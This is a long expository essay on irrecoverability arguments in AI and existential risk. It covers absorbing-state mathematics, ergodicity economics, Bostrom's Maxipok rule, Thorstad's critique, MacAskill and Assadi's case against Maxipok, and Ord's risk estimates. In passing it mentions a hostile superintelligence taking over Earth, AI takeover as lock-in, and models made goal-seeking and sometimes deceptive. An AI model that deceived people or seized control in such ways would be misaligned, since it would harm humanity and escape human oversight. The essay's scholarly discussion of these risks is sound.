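# Existential catastrophe as an absorbing state: irrecoverability arguments in AI risk

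## What an absorbing state is, and what it does to repeated risks

An existential catastrophe is the premature extinction of humanity, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for a good future. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea into academic debate in 2002, and much of the case for treating artificial intelligence as a special priority now rests on it. The argument is that people can repair and learn from other harms from AI, even severe ones, but after an existential catastrophe humanity cannot recover or try again, and it loses everything that would have come afterwards.

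An absorbing state is one that a process can enter but never leave. The simplest model of existential risk has two states: civilisation continues, or it has ended. In each period (a year, a century, one run of a dangerous experiment), civilisation passes from the first state to the second with some probability r, and the probability of coming back is zero. A world war or a financial crash leaves civilisation in the first state, because recovery remains possible, however slow. The model is crude because it lumps extinction together with permanent losses that people would live through, including the worst forms of lock-in. Lock-in means entering an arrangement of power or values that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave.

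### Constant risk

Suppose each exposure carries the same risk r, independent of the others. The chance of surviving one exposure is 1 − r, so the chance of surviving n of them is (1 − r)^n. If r is 1 in 10,000, civilisation has about a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 exposures, a 37% chance of surviving 10,000, and less than a 1% chance of surviving 50,000. As n grows, the chance of survival approaches zero. A smaller r only delays the catastrophe, which comes after 1/r exposures on average.

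Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk and former trader, and several co-authors built a policy argument on this arithmetic in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). They define ruin as a loss that ends the process and rules out recovery, as when a gambler loses everything and can no longer play. They depict ruin as an absorbing barrier and warn against judging such risks one at a time. A 1-in-10,000 chance of ruin looks reasonable as a one-off, but so does the next one, and a policy of accepting such risks ends in ruin with probability 1. They conclude that when an action might cause irreversible global harm, its proponents must show with near-certainty that it is safe. They apply this standard to genetically modified crops but not to nuclear energy, because they consider the damage from nuclear accidents limited and better understood.

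The mathematics is right for a constant risk that people run forever, but people who survive a risk once don't have to run it again. Ten exposures at 1 in 10,000 each add up to about a 0.1% chance of ruin, and the total grows no further if a society stops after ten.

### Falling risk

The risk may also change over time. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) analysed the survival probabilities of anything whose failure would be permanent, from the data on a hard drive to a species. The chance of lasting for ever is the product of the chances of surviving each successive period. This product is zero if those chances stay constant below 1, but positive if they rise towards 1 fast enough.

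Suppose a civilisation faces a 10% risk of ending this century, 5% in the next, 2.5% in the one after, and so on, with the risk halving each time. Its chance of surviving for ever is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 and so on. This product falls to 0.82 after four centuries and then levels off at about 0.81. The civilisation therefore has about an 81% chance of never ending, even though every century carries some risk.

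*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives the exact condition for how fast risk must fall to leave a chance of surviving for ever. Let δ(t) be the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time at time t. The probability of surviving for ever is exp(−∫δ(t)dt), with the integral running from now to infinity. This is above zero if and only if the integral, which is the cumulative risk, is finite. A risk that falls towards zero can still fall too slowly to meet this condition. Suppose the risk is 10% in the first century, 5% in the second, 3.3% in the third and 2.5% in the fourth (a tenth divided by the number of the century). The sum of these risks is infinite, so catastrophe is certain eventually, though a civilisation on that path still has about a 24% chance of surviving a million centuries.

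Redundancy can reduce the risk. Eubanks imagines someone who keeps copies of data on drives that each have a 50% chance of failing every year. If they add one drive a year and restore the lost copies from the survivors, the data has a 29% chance of lasting for ever. This works only if the drives fail independently. Any constant chance of an event that destroys all the copies at once, such as a giant comet, brings the data's chance of lasting for ever back to zero.

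The claim that small risks accumulate to certainty therefore assumes that the risk will not fall quickly enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect that it will. As a society grows richer, extra consumption matters less to its members and they have more to lose, so they will pay more for safety, and the hazard may rise for a time and then fall. Their result depends on reasonably good policy, and they acknowledge that writers who believe in such a temporary "time of perils" have mostly asserted it without much defence. Whether the risk will fall quickly enough remains an open question, which the concept of an absorbing state cannot settle.

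### Infinite costs

Taleb and co-authors also make an argument that doesn't depend on the risk being repeated. They measure harm as destruction added up over the time it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, while the benefits of a risky action are finite. Cost-benefit analysis, which compares gains and losses weighted by their probabilities, is therefore no help in judging such an action.

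This argument proves too much, because it gives any chance of ruin, however small, an infinite expected loss. It therefore cannot rank a vaccine programme with a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin against a weapons programme with a one-in-ten chance. Doing nothing also has an infinite expected loss, because it leaves some chance of ruin from an asteroid or from a pandemic that the vaccine would have stopped. Taleb and co-authors try to limit the problem by treating some risks as practically zero, since life on Earth has survived some three billion years of natural variation. But a probability that is practically zero is still not zero, so by their own arithmetic the expected loss is still infinite.

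One could instead compare the probabilities of ruin directly and choose the option with the lowest, which is close to Bostrom's Maxipok rule. This restores a ranking, but if applied strictly, it would justify any finite sacrifice for a one-in-a-trillion reduction in the chance of ruin.

Another problem with the argument from ruin is that a constant risk makes ruin inevitable but doesn't easily make the expected loss infinite. Ruin destroys the future that would otherwise have happened, and at a constant risk r that future lasts 1/r periods on average. If r is 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected loss is about ten thousand years of civilisation, which is enormous but finite as long as the value of each year stays within some limit. Growth doesn't easily change this. Value would have to grow exponentially, at least as fast as the risk reduces the chance of survival, but even a civilisation that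 spread through space at the speed of light would reach a volume that grows only with the cube of time. Without such growth, the expected future can be infinite only if the risk falls, and then ruin may no longer be inevitable. (It still is in odd cases, like the slow path of 10%, 5% and 3.3% above.)

### Ergodicity and the coin game

A separate criticism of expected values comes from physics. A process is ergodic if one system's average over time equals the average over many systems at one time. Dice are a simple example, because one person who throws a die ten thousand times will get nearly the same average score as ten thousand people who each throw once.

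Repeated bets can increase average wealth while most gamblers lose money. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) uses a game in which a fair coin adds 50% to a gambler's stake on heads and takes away 40% on tails. The average stake grows by 5% a round, because half of 1.5 plus half of 0.6 is 1.05. But a gambler who gets one head and one tail has multiplied the stake by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of 10% in two rounds, or about 5% a round. If many gamblers start with $100 each and play a hundred rounds, their average stake grows to about $13,000, while the typical gambler, with fifty heads and fifty tails, has 52 cents. Only about 14% have more than they started with. A few very lucky players hold nearly all the money, and the others get none of it unless the players have agreed to share.

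The same thing can happen in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) uses this coin game to show that maximising expected reward can produce a policy whose reward shrinks in the long run.

Peters has developed such examples into a programme called ergodicity economics. He advises people to maximise the growth rate of their wealth over time and to distrust expected values that no single person will experience. When each round multiplies the stake, this means maximising the average change in the stake's logarithm, and the coin game is a bad bet by that measure.

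The coin game has no absorbing state, though. The stake dwindles but never reaches zero, and a long run of heads would restore it. Absorption and the failure of ergodicity are different properties, but writers on existential risk often treat them as the same. In the two-state model with a constant risk, the two averages agree in the long run, because any one civilisation spends almost all of time in the ended state, and at a late enough date nearly every civilisation in a large collection is in that state. The averages differ when the risk falls. On the halving path, each civilisation either lasts for ever or ends for good, so its own long-run average is either 100% or 0% alive, while the average across the collection is 81%.

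### Cowen's gamble

A thought experiment that the economist Tyler Cowen put to the philosopher William MacAskill combines the two ideas. It appears in Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation (Ep. 156)* (2022). A demon offers a 51% chance of doubling the world, including its whole future, and a 49% chance that everything disappears. When MacAskill asked for better odds, Cowen offered 90 to 10, with the gamble repeated 200 times.

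Each round multiplies expected value by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so 200 rounds multiply it by roughly 10^51. The chance that anything is left is 0.9^200, or about 1 in 1.4 billion. All the expected value comes from that one outcome, in which the world's value has doubled 200 times.

Cowen had earlier offered the 51% version to the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, who accepted it. In the exchange, which *fermi paradox and the st petersburg paradox* reproduces, Bankman-Fried was asked what would be left after many rounds and replied that repetition might instead lead to an enormously valuable existence. MacAskill was unwilling to take the 51% bet but had no tidy reason for refusing. MacAskill said that, intuitively, value has steeply diminishing returns. But refusing on that ground would mean believing that the future as it stands is already close to the upper limit of value, which looked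 hard to defend.

Some writers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, think ergodicity supplies the missing reason. Longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, usually judge actions by expected value. These writers think this obscures the effect of repetition, and that when gains and losses multiply and the bets recur, one should look at the path of a single world through time. For example, a funder might back laboratories that create dangerous viruses in order to prepare vaccines. Each grant may look good in expectation, but a catastrophic leak becomes more likely as the grants accumulate. The view is attractive because a longtermist could use it to refuse Cowen's gamble without discounting future people or becoming risk-averse in general.

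But the expected value calculation already accounts for the repetition, because it includes the figure of 0.9^200. The problem is risk neutrality, which means valuing a world twice as good exactly twice as much. A risk-neutral agent knows the odds and still accepts the gamble because 2^200 is so large.

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, allows other attitudes to risk. An agent assigns a utility to each outcome, extinction included, and picks the option with the highest average utility. Suppose the present world has a value of 1, extinction has a value of 0, and utility is the square root of value. The agent then refuses the 51% bet, because its average utility is 0.51 × √2, or about 0.72, which is less than the 1 the agent already has. But that much risk aversion doesn't stop the agent from playing all 200 rounds of Cowen's second version, because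 each round multiplies average utility by 0.9 × √2, or about 1.27.

A utility function with a ceiling does better. Suppose a world of value x has utility x/(1 + x), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The present world scores 0.5. The 200-round package scores less than one billionth, because the chance that any world survives is that small, so the agent turns it down. If offered the rounds one at a time, the same agent would take two, be indifferent about a third and then stop. This also softens MacAskill's worry, because refusing the package only requires thinking that the future we now have is worth more than a billionth of the best possible one. The drawback is that each further flourishing world counts for less than the one before, which many utilitarians will not accept.

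The growth rule also rejects Cowen's gamble, but for a bad reason. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the rule rejects any bet with any chance of total loss, even a one-in-a-trillion chance in a single round, and it cannot rank two such bets. Treating an outcome as infinitely bad creates the same problem. Peters and Gell-Mann say they did not develop their methods for a bet after which the player dies, which is the closest case to extinction that they discuss.

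### Peters and the economists

Economists have objected to the programme more broadly. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, argue that "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility", because they maximise an average over imagined worlds, only one of which will exist. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, answer that expected utility is a way of ranking probability distributions. It doesn't require anyone to receive the average or assume anything about how a process unfolds over time.

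They also offer a counterexample to the growth rule. A person with $10,000 can choose a process that is certain to divide their wealth by a thousand in each of three rounds, leaving a small fraction of a cent. The alternative multiplies wealth by ten each round, except for a 1-in-10,000 chance each time of a loss that leaves practically nothing. This second process has a more than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million. The first has the higher average growth rate because the rare loss drags down the second's average, but virtually nobody would choose the first. Of the objections, this one matters most for arguments about extinction, because it shows what happens when a tiny chance of near-ruin dominates the calculation.

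Peters (2020) responded in *Nature Physics* with *Reply to: Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, and the dispute continued elsewhere. In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Matthew Ford and John Kay argue that ergodicity economics is old-fashioned growth maximisation with a new metaphysical justification. Peters and ten co-authors, in their *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"* (2023), say that Ford and Kay misread the theory, and cite laboratory experiments in which it predicts people's choices better than expected utility does. Ford and Kay (2024) maintain their criticism in *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*.

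Peters and Adamou show that the two theories recommend the same choices whenever the utility function matches the dynamics, as a logarithmic function does for a stake that changes multiplicatively. In those cases, the dispute is only about whether the logarithm comes from a person's circumstances or from their attitude to risk. The experiments may support Peters's account of how people bet with money, but they don't bear on whether expected utility theory can represent an irreversible outcome, which it plainly can.

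Bostrom's case for putting existential risk first rests on expected value. He argues that the future could contain so many good lives that even a minute reduction in the chance of losing it outweighs almost anything else a person could do. His argument does not rely on ergodicity, which was largely introduced by later writers, some of whom offer it as a correction to this kind of expected value reasoning.

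## Bostrom's Maxipok rule and the value of avoiding a permanent loss

Bostrom set out this expected value argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He grades a risk by its scope, severity and probability. Scope runs from a single person to almost all future generations, and severity from barely noticeable to "crushing", which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. Existential risks are at the top of both scales, so he ranks them above all other risks of the same probability, and the rest of the argument is about how far above.

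Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to disagree. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion. If 1% survive and recover, their descendants may still have nearly all of that time, which would be lost if everyone died.

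Bostrom then estimates the size of the loss. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, there could be 10^16 future lives. Cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, therefore saves 100 million lives in expectation (10^16 ÷ 10^8).

This is his most cautious figure. If future minds run on computers spread through space, he estimates room for at least 10^52 lives of ordinary length. Suppose that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right. Bostrom says that cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would still be worth 10^20 lives. (His own inputs give 10^30.)

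These sums assume that every extra life adds the same value, whenever it is lived and whether or not that person would have existed anyway. Bostrom points out that other moral views also give reasons to avoid extinction. The philosopher Robert Adams, for example, sees the future of humanity as a shared project to which people owe some loyalty. But loyalty to a project gives no reason to multiply by 10^16, so views like this support a weaker priority.

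### The rule

Bostrom derives the Maxipok rule from these numbers. Under this rule, people acting for the good of humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He calls it "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion" and accepts that there are other moral ends. He intends it to help people set priorities, because altruism is scarce and he thinks directing it to other projects does far less good.

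Maxipok is easy to confuse with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Bostrom rejects maximin because nobody can remove existential risk completely. For example, a change in the vacuum of space that began in a distant galaxy a billion years ago could destroy the Earth at any moment. Extinction is therefore the worst case of every action, and maximin would recommend whichever action is best if extinction is imminent. Bostrom writes that this implies we should all "start partying as if there were no tomorrow". Maxipok avoids this result because it compares how likely the catastrophe is under each action.

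An OK outcome must avoid four kinds of catastrophe. Bostrom defines them in terms of technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest any civilisation could achieve.

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches maturity.
- **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", and achieves only a small part of the value it could have.
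- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later developments ruin them for good.

Bostrom's four classes of existential catastrophe are all permanent by definition. If humanity escaped from a stagnation after 10,000 years, it would not count as permanent stagnation. The definitions therefore can't show that any particular disaster would be permanent, which is a prediction that needs its own evidence.

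Bostrom says that extinction and stagnation are purely descriptive categories, while flawed realisation and ruination depend on a value judgement. He imagines unconscious machines replacing humanity and building a rich civilisation that nobody is there to enjoy. Whether this is a catastrophe depends on whether value requires consciousness. The descriptive categories also need a value judgement if they are to support giving priority to reducing existential risk. Someone who thinks a modest, unchanging civilisation could be nearly as good as a technologically mature one can agree that it counts as permanent stagnation and still deny that it is a great loss. Bostrom says that existential catastrophes are not bad by definition, since one might prevent a worse one.

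### Does permanence make the loss large?

Bostrom's multiplication assumes that reducing risk today raises the chance that all 10^16 lives will exist by the same amount. This is right only if a civilisation that survives today's dangers also survives nearly all later ones. The philosopher David Thorstad examines the case where this condition fails in *High risk, low reward*, starting from a model by fellow philosopher Toby Ord.

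In this model, every century carries the same risk r of extinction, each one that civilisation survives has the same value v, and extinction is an absorbing state. The expected value of the future is therefore v(1 − r)/r, by the survival formula given earlier. The future is worth four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% a century, and almost a thousand if it is 0.1%.

If people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged, the chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v/r, because it secures this century and the chance of later ones. The reduction is therefore worth f × v, which doesn't depend on r, because a higher risk gives people more to prevent but also shortens the expected future they save. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth as much as halving it from 2% to 1%. Removing this century's risk entirely adds only v, the value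 of one more century.

The result is worse for Bostrom's argument if the cut is measured in percentage points, as he measures it. Cutting the risk by an amount d is worth d × v/r, so each percentage point is worth less when the background risk is high. With his billion lives a century and a constant 20% risk each century, his cut of one millionth of a percentage point saves 50 lives in expectation, compared with his figure of 100 million.

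Thorstad also tries assumptions more favorable to Bostrom. In one, the value of each century grows steadily, so that the hundredth is worth a hundred times the first. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth half a century at a 20% risk and 500 centuries at a 0.02% risk. Faster growth raises both figures but widens the gap between them. Even if people could cut the risk by a tenth in every century, the gain at a 20% risk would be only five-ninths of a century. Under all these assumptions, the case for reducing existential risk is strongest for people who think the risk is low.

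Extinction is permanent in every version of the model, but the value of preventing it ranges from modest to enormous, depending on how much good the future would otherwise have held.

### The time of perils

The usual reply is that the risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. Suppose it is 1 in 6 this century, which is Ord's estimate, and 0.01% in each later century. If civilisation survives this century, its future is worth about 10,000v, where v is the value of one century. Removing this century's risk raises the chance of survival from 5/6 to 1, so it adds about 1,667v. If the risk were the same in every century, removing this century's risk would add only v.

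Thorstad finds that this works only if the danger passes quickly and the later risk is very low. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, assuming a risk of 20% per century until the danger passes.

| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
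| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to devote a lot of resources to surviving the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

The argument for priority therefore depends on a lasting safe state as well as a lasting bad one, and the safe state has to be extremely safe. If the risk after this century is 0.01% per century, reducing existential risk by Bostrom's one millionth of a percentage point is worth 100,000 lives. For it to be worth most of the 100 million lives he estimates, civilisation would have to survive most of ten million centuries, which requires a risk well below 1 in 10 million per century.

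Thorstad doubts that anyone has given a good reason to expect such a fall in risk. Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would become wiser, but neither explained how wisdom would reduce the risk so much. An early version of Aschenbrenner's growth model predicts a fall, but it treats consumption as the source of danger, while most people who think the risk is high blame technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only about 1 in 10,000 a century. Thorstad doubts that settlement would protect them from a hostile superintelligence, because one that could take over the Earth could probably also reach Mars.

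### Objections to Thorstad

Some of Thorstad's critics deny that the greatest risks recur every century. *Extinction risk and longtermism* distinguishes the risk of living in a dangerous state, such as a world with nuclear weapons, from the risk of passing through a transition, such as the invention of superintelligent AI. The danger from a transition may largely end once people have survived it. If superintelligence is impossible, it poses no danger in any century. A benign AI with lasting control might also suppress the remaining risks. The essay suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival.

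A small chance that the risk will fall sharply after this century makes removing this century's risk much more valuable. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the risk will fall from 1 in 6 to 0.01% after this century, and a 95% chance that it will stay at 1 in 6 forever. Removing this century's risk then adds about 84v on average, nearly all of it from the 5% case. Uncertainty about the level of a constant risk does not have this effect, because removing this century's risk is worth v whatever that level is.

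The blogger Bentham's Bulldog takes the argument further in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a response to another paper in which Thorstad makes similar points. If there is a 10% chance that a state of almost no risk is possible, and a 10% chance that a civilisation saved from one catastrophe would reach it before another struck, the value of preventing the first catastrophe falls by a factor of 100. That reduction hardly matters if there could be 10^52 future lives. A reader objected that the argument for longtermism now also needs the premise that some dangerous technology, if people use it well, can remove all the other risks, which many people do not believe.

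In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, Thorstad answered that such critics assign sizeable probabilities to strong claims without offering much new evidence. Anyone can invent more claims with low probabilities and high stakes, just as critics of Pascal's wager can invent more gods who reward belief.

This is a good answer to calculations that rest on 10^52 lives, where almost any probability is enough to support the conclusion. It is weaker against a 5% chance that the risk will fall, since the claim that risk will stay at 1 in 6 forever is also strong, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give at least some reason to doubt it. Thorstad also sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the period of danger, saying in a footnote that the questions it raises are too difficult for one paper. Both critics rely on that possibility, and its omission matters a lot to people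 who think AI is the main threat this century. Still, the critics' modest probabilities support only a modest multiple unless the safe state is almost perfectly safe, and neither critic shows that it would be.

### Losses that are permanent but partial

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) accept that the future could be vast and that reducing existential risk is important, but argue that it should not be the only priority. People may be able to make the future permanently better or worse without causing or preventing a catastrophe.

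They compare each action with a baseline in which the time or money goes to waste. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe in the baseline, and K the expected value of the future if civilisation avoids it. Let P′ and K′ be the same quantities if people take the action. Counting a catastrophe as zero, the action's total effect on expected value is

(P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K).

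They call the part before the plus sign the action's existential impact and the part after it the trajectory impact. Under Maxipok, only the existential impact matters.

In their main example, terrorists could soon use biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce this century's extinction risk from 1% to 0%. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, which would make civilisation 5% worse at all future times. If an undamaged future is worth 1, the existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. Expected value falls from 0.99 to 0.95. Under Maxipok, the government is still the better choice, because a 5% loss is too small to be an existential catastrophe.

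Both losses in this example are permanent, so permanence can't be the reason to avoid one and accept the other. The choice has to depend on their sizes and probabilities. With the same 5% loss, the government would be worth having if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

### Dichotomy

Such cases would not arise if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and no action could produce anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this claim Dichotomy. Bostrom has made the related point that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. The paper considers three reasons to believe Dichotomy.

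Bostrom has suggested that many civilisations that are good enough will approach the best possible course over time, much as a planet's gravity captures objects that come close enough. One economic argument for this is that people soon run out of selfish uses for great wealth, so a very rich society might spend nearly everything on moral aims. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires have no limit, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to be richer than everyone else. People may also have mistaken moral aims, such as filling space with temples to a favoured god. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments at all.

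Value might also have a ceiling, as in the utility function that justified turning down Cowen's gamble. A world of a hundred billion free and happy people may seem so good that a much larger one could hardly be better. If so, most futures without a catastrophe might be close to the ceiling. But the ceiling would have to be low enough for most futures to come near it and high enough that the present world does not. It is also hard to believe that badness has a limit, since a world of torture with ten times as many victims seems about ten times worse. If goodness has a limit and badness doesn't, bad futures can differ enormously in value, and Dichotomy fails. Even a tiny chance of the worst futures could then make humanity's survival bad in expectation, in which case Maxipok would be the wrong rule.

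The remaining defence is that the best uses of resources may be so much better than all other likely uses that any future without them is almost worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi make this precise by asking whether other likely uses with positive value are on average less than a thousandth as good as the best. The evidence from human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and in one survey more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about whether the best uses are that much better.

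Even if this last claim is true, different groups may control different parts of space. If a tenth of all resources goes to people who use them in the best way, the future has about a tenth of its possible value, and a political settlement that gives them a fifth would double that value. This is the best argument in the paper, because it doesn't depend on any view about which uses are best. One reader replied that if there were a vast number of groups, their differences would average out, so the total value would be hard to influence and the main task would be to survive until resources were divided. That may be so, but an early settlement between a few powers would leave much more to influence.

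MacAskill and Assadi also consider the claim that the effects of anything short of an existential catastrophe disappear over time. They note that this would support preventing only the end of civilisation, not an AI takeover after which the machines continued civilisation. They think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. In place of Maxipok, they suggest working on "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

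### Replies to the case against Maxipok

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who had earlier argued against a strong form of Maxipok, replied to MacAskill and Assadi's paper in comments collected in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*. Cotton-Barratt objects that a rule of thumb can't be false, only worse than other rules people could follow, and that a few cases where it fails don't show it is worse. The paper had replaced Bostrom's rule with the precise claim that, in the most important decisions, any action that is nearly the best overall must also be nearly the best on existential impact. Cotton-Barratt doubts that supporters of Maxipok ever held this.

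Cotton-Barratt also proposes a weaker form of Dichotomy: most things that people could lock in, if they lead away from the best futures at all, would leave less than a tenth of the value otherwise possible. They would then be existential catastrophes, and following Maxipok already means trying to prevent them. Cotton-Barratt accepts some exceptions, such as dividing the universe equally between a civilisation that uses it well and one that doesn't.

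The objection about rules of thumb fits Bostrom's wording, but he also wrote that reducing existential risk should be "a dominant consideration" in impersonal moral action. Exceptions to such an important rule should be rare, or at least recognisable in advance. Nobody in the exchange shows how often real choices resemble the world government example, so the weaker Dichotomy remains a guess about which kinds of lock-in are likely.

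Maxipok may still have practical advantages. Another reader argued that rival states could agree not to end the world much more easily than they could agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. But the rule gives little guidance when people disagree about what reduces the risk, because both sides can claim to be following it. A comment on *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the paper, gives the example of whether to slow AI development or press on in the hope of solving alignment before less careful developers build a dangerous system.

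## Ord's The Precipice: collapse, lock-in and keeping options open

The case for priority depends partly on which disasters would be permanent. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by the outcome they would make permanent. He distinguishes extinction, an unrecoverable collapse in which people survive without civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia in which civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form with little or no value.

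Extinction comes closest to a true absorbing state, although Bostrom considers the possibility that another intelligent species might evolve in the billion or so years that Earth remains habitable. He thinks this is far from certain, and less likely if the disaster also killed the great apes. Collapse and dystopia are permanent only if something stops people from recovering or escaping.

People usually make technologies safe by trial and error, but Ord argues that existential risks require foresight because an existential catastrophe would be permanent. Bostrom agrees, and adds that few institutions can reliably get their precautions right the first time. He worries that clumsy precautions could create oppressive security bureaucracies and even increase the risk.

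Foresight can still draw on experience, though, because people can learn from near misses. Ord describes how a Soviet submarine captain prepared to fire a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The commander of the flotilla, who happened to be on board, refused his consent. Ord worries that such lessons may come too late for AI. He told Robert Wiblin in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) that a sudden jump in AI progress could skip the smaller failures that would otherwise lead people to regulate AI.

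### The 2020 estimates

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at 1 in 6, the figure in the headline of AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). He put the risk from unaligned AI, whose goals conflict with ours, at 1 in 10, more than half of the total. He gave 1 in 30 for pandemics and 1 in 1,000 each for climate change and nuclear war. These were personal judgements, mostly rounded to the nearest factor of ten.

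In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said that none of the figures had changed much, and he gave no new ones. He thought climate risk had fallen, partly because emissions were no longer on the worst path and partly because scientists had narrowed the range of likely warming. He thought nuclear risk had risen with the war in Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. He saw both good and bad signs on pandemics. Scientists had produced Covid vaccines within a year, but risky research on viruses continued much as before.

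Ord saw changes in both directions on AI, too. Governments had begun to take the danger seriously, but the largest technology companies were now racing each other. Language models had learned a lot about human values from text, and they were not inherently agents, unlike the game-playing systems he had worried about in 2020. But by November 2025, in *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, Ord was discussing models that reinforcement learning had made goal-seeking and sometimes deceptive.

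All these figures depend on a judgement about permanence. A nuclear war counts towards the 1 in 1,000 only if humanity never recovers from it.

### Why a collapse might be permanent

Bostrom expects that people would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse of global civilisation, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why recovery would not occur. He suggests that the disaster might destroy some resource that recovery requires, that the human gene pool might degenerate for good, or that some discovery might enable tiny groups to bring down any civilisation and nobody could get rid of the knowledge. The last explanation is odd, because that knowledge would have to survive a collapse in which people lost most of their other knowledge. Ord had the same difficulty with nuclear war, and didn't rate the risk higher partly because he knew of no solid account of how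 existing arsenals could permanently end civilisation.

We can use the mathematics of absorbing states to estimate whether a collapsed civilisation would recover before going extinct. If recovery has a small constant chance q per century and extinction a small constant chance e, the chance that recovery comes first is about q/(q + e). Suppose q is 1% and the only threat is the natural extinction risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century. The survivors then have a 99% chance of recovering, after about ten thousand years on average. If there are so few survivors that e is also 1%, the chance falls to 50%. Aird (2021) argues along these lines that a collapsed civilisation might quickly either recover or go extinct, which would make collapse less of an existential risk in itself.

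A collapse can be permanent only if the chance of recovery falls over time. If that chance is 10% in the first century and halves in each later one, as tools rust and skills die out, the chance of never recovering is about 81%, leaving extinction aside. This is the same as the chance that the civilisation in the earlier example lasts for ever when its risk halves each century.

A collapse would not be an existential catastrophe if humanity eventually recovered, however slowly, though the people who lived through it would suffer a great deal. Bostrom describes a delay of even several million years as brief in this context, and such a delay would take up less than 1% of the time the Earth has left.

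### The evidence on recovery

In the most detailed study, Luisa Rodriguez, who researches global catastrophes, asked whether a collapse would lead fairly directly to extinction, within about a generation. Rodriguez defines a collapse as nearly all of the world's critical systems, such as industrial food, water and power, failing together for more than six months.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
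|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe cooling | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary cooling | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. In the mildest case, stored food and other supplies would give people between a year and a decade to learn how to feed themselves, and over a billion people already live by subsistence farming. The study also considers counterevidence from the Franklin expedition, whose members were fit and well supplied but died when stranded in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did.

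Another reason for optimism is that survivors would be scattered. Suppose 8 million people live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. Rodriguez warns that this estimate is too low if the same events threaten many groups. A 1% chance of a further disaster that kills everyone, such as a second engineered pandemic, would make extinction about 30 times as likely.

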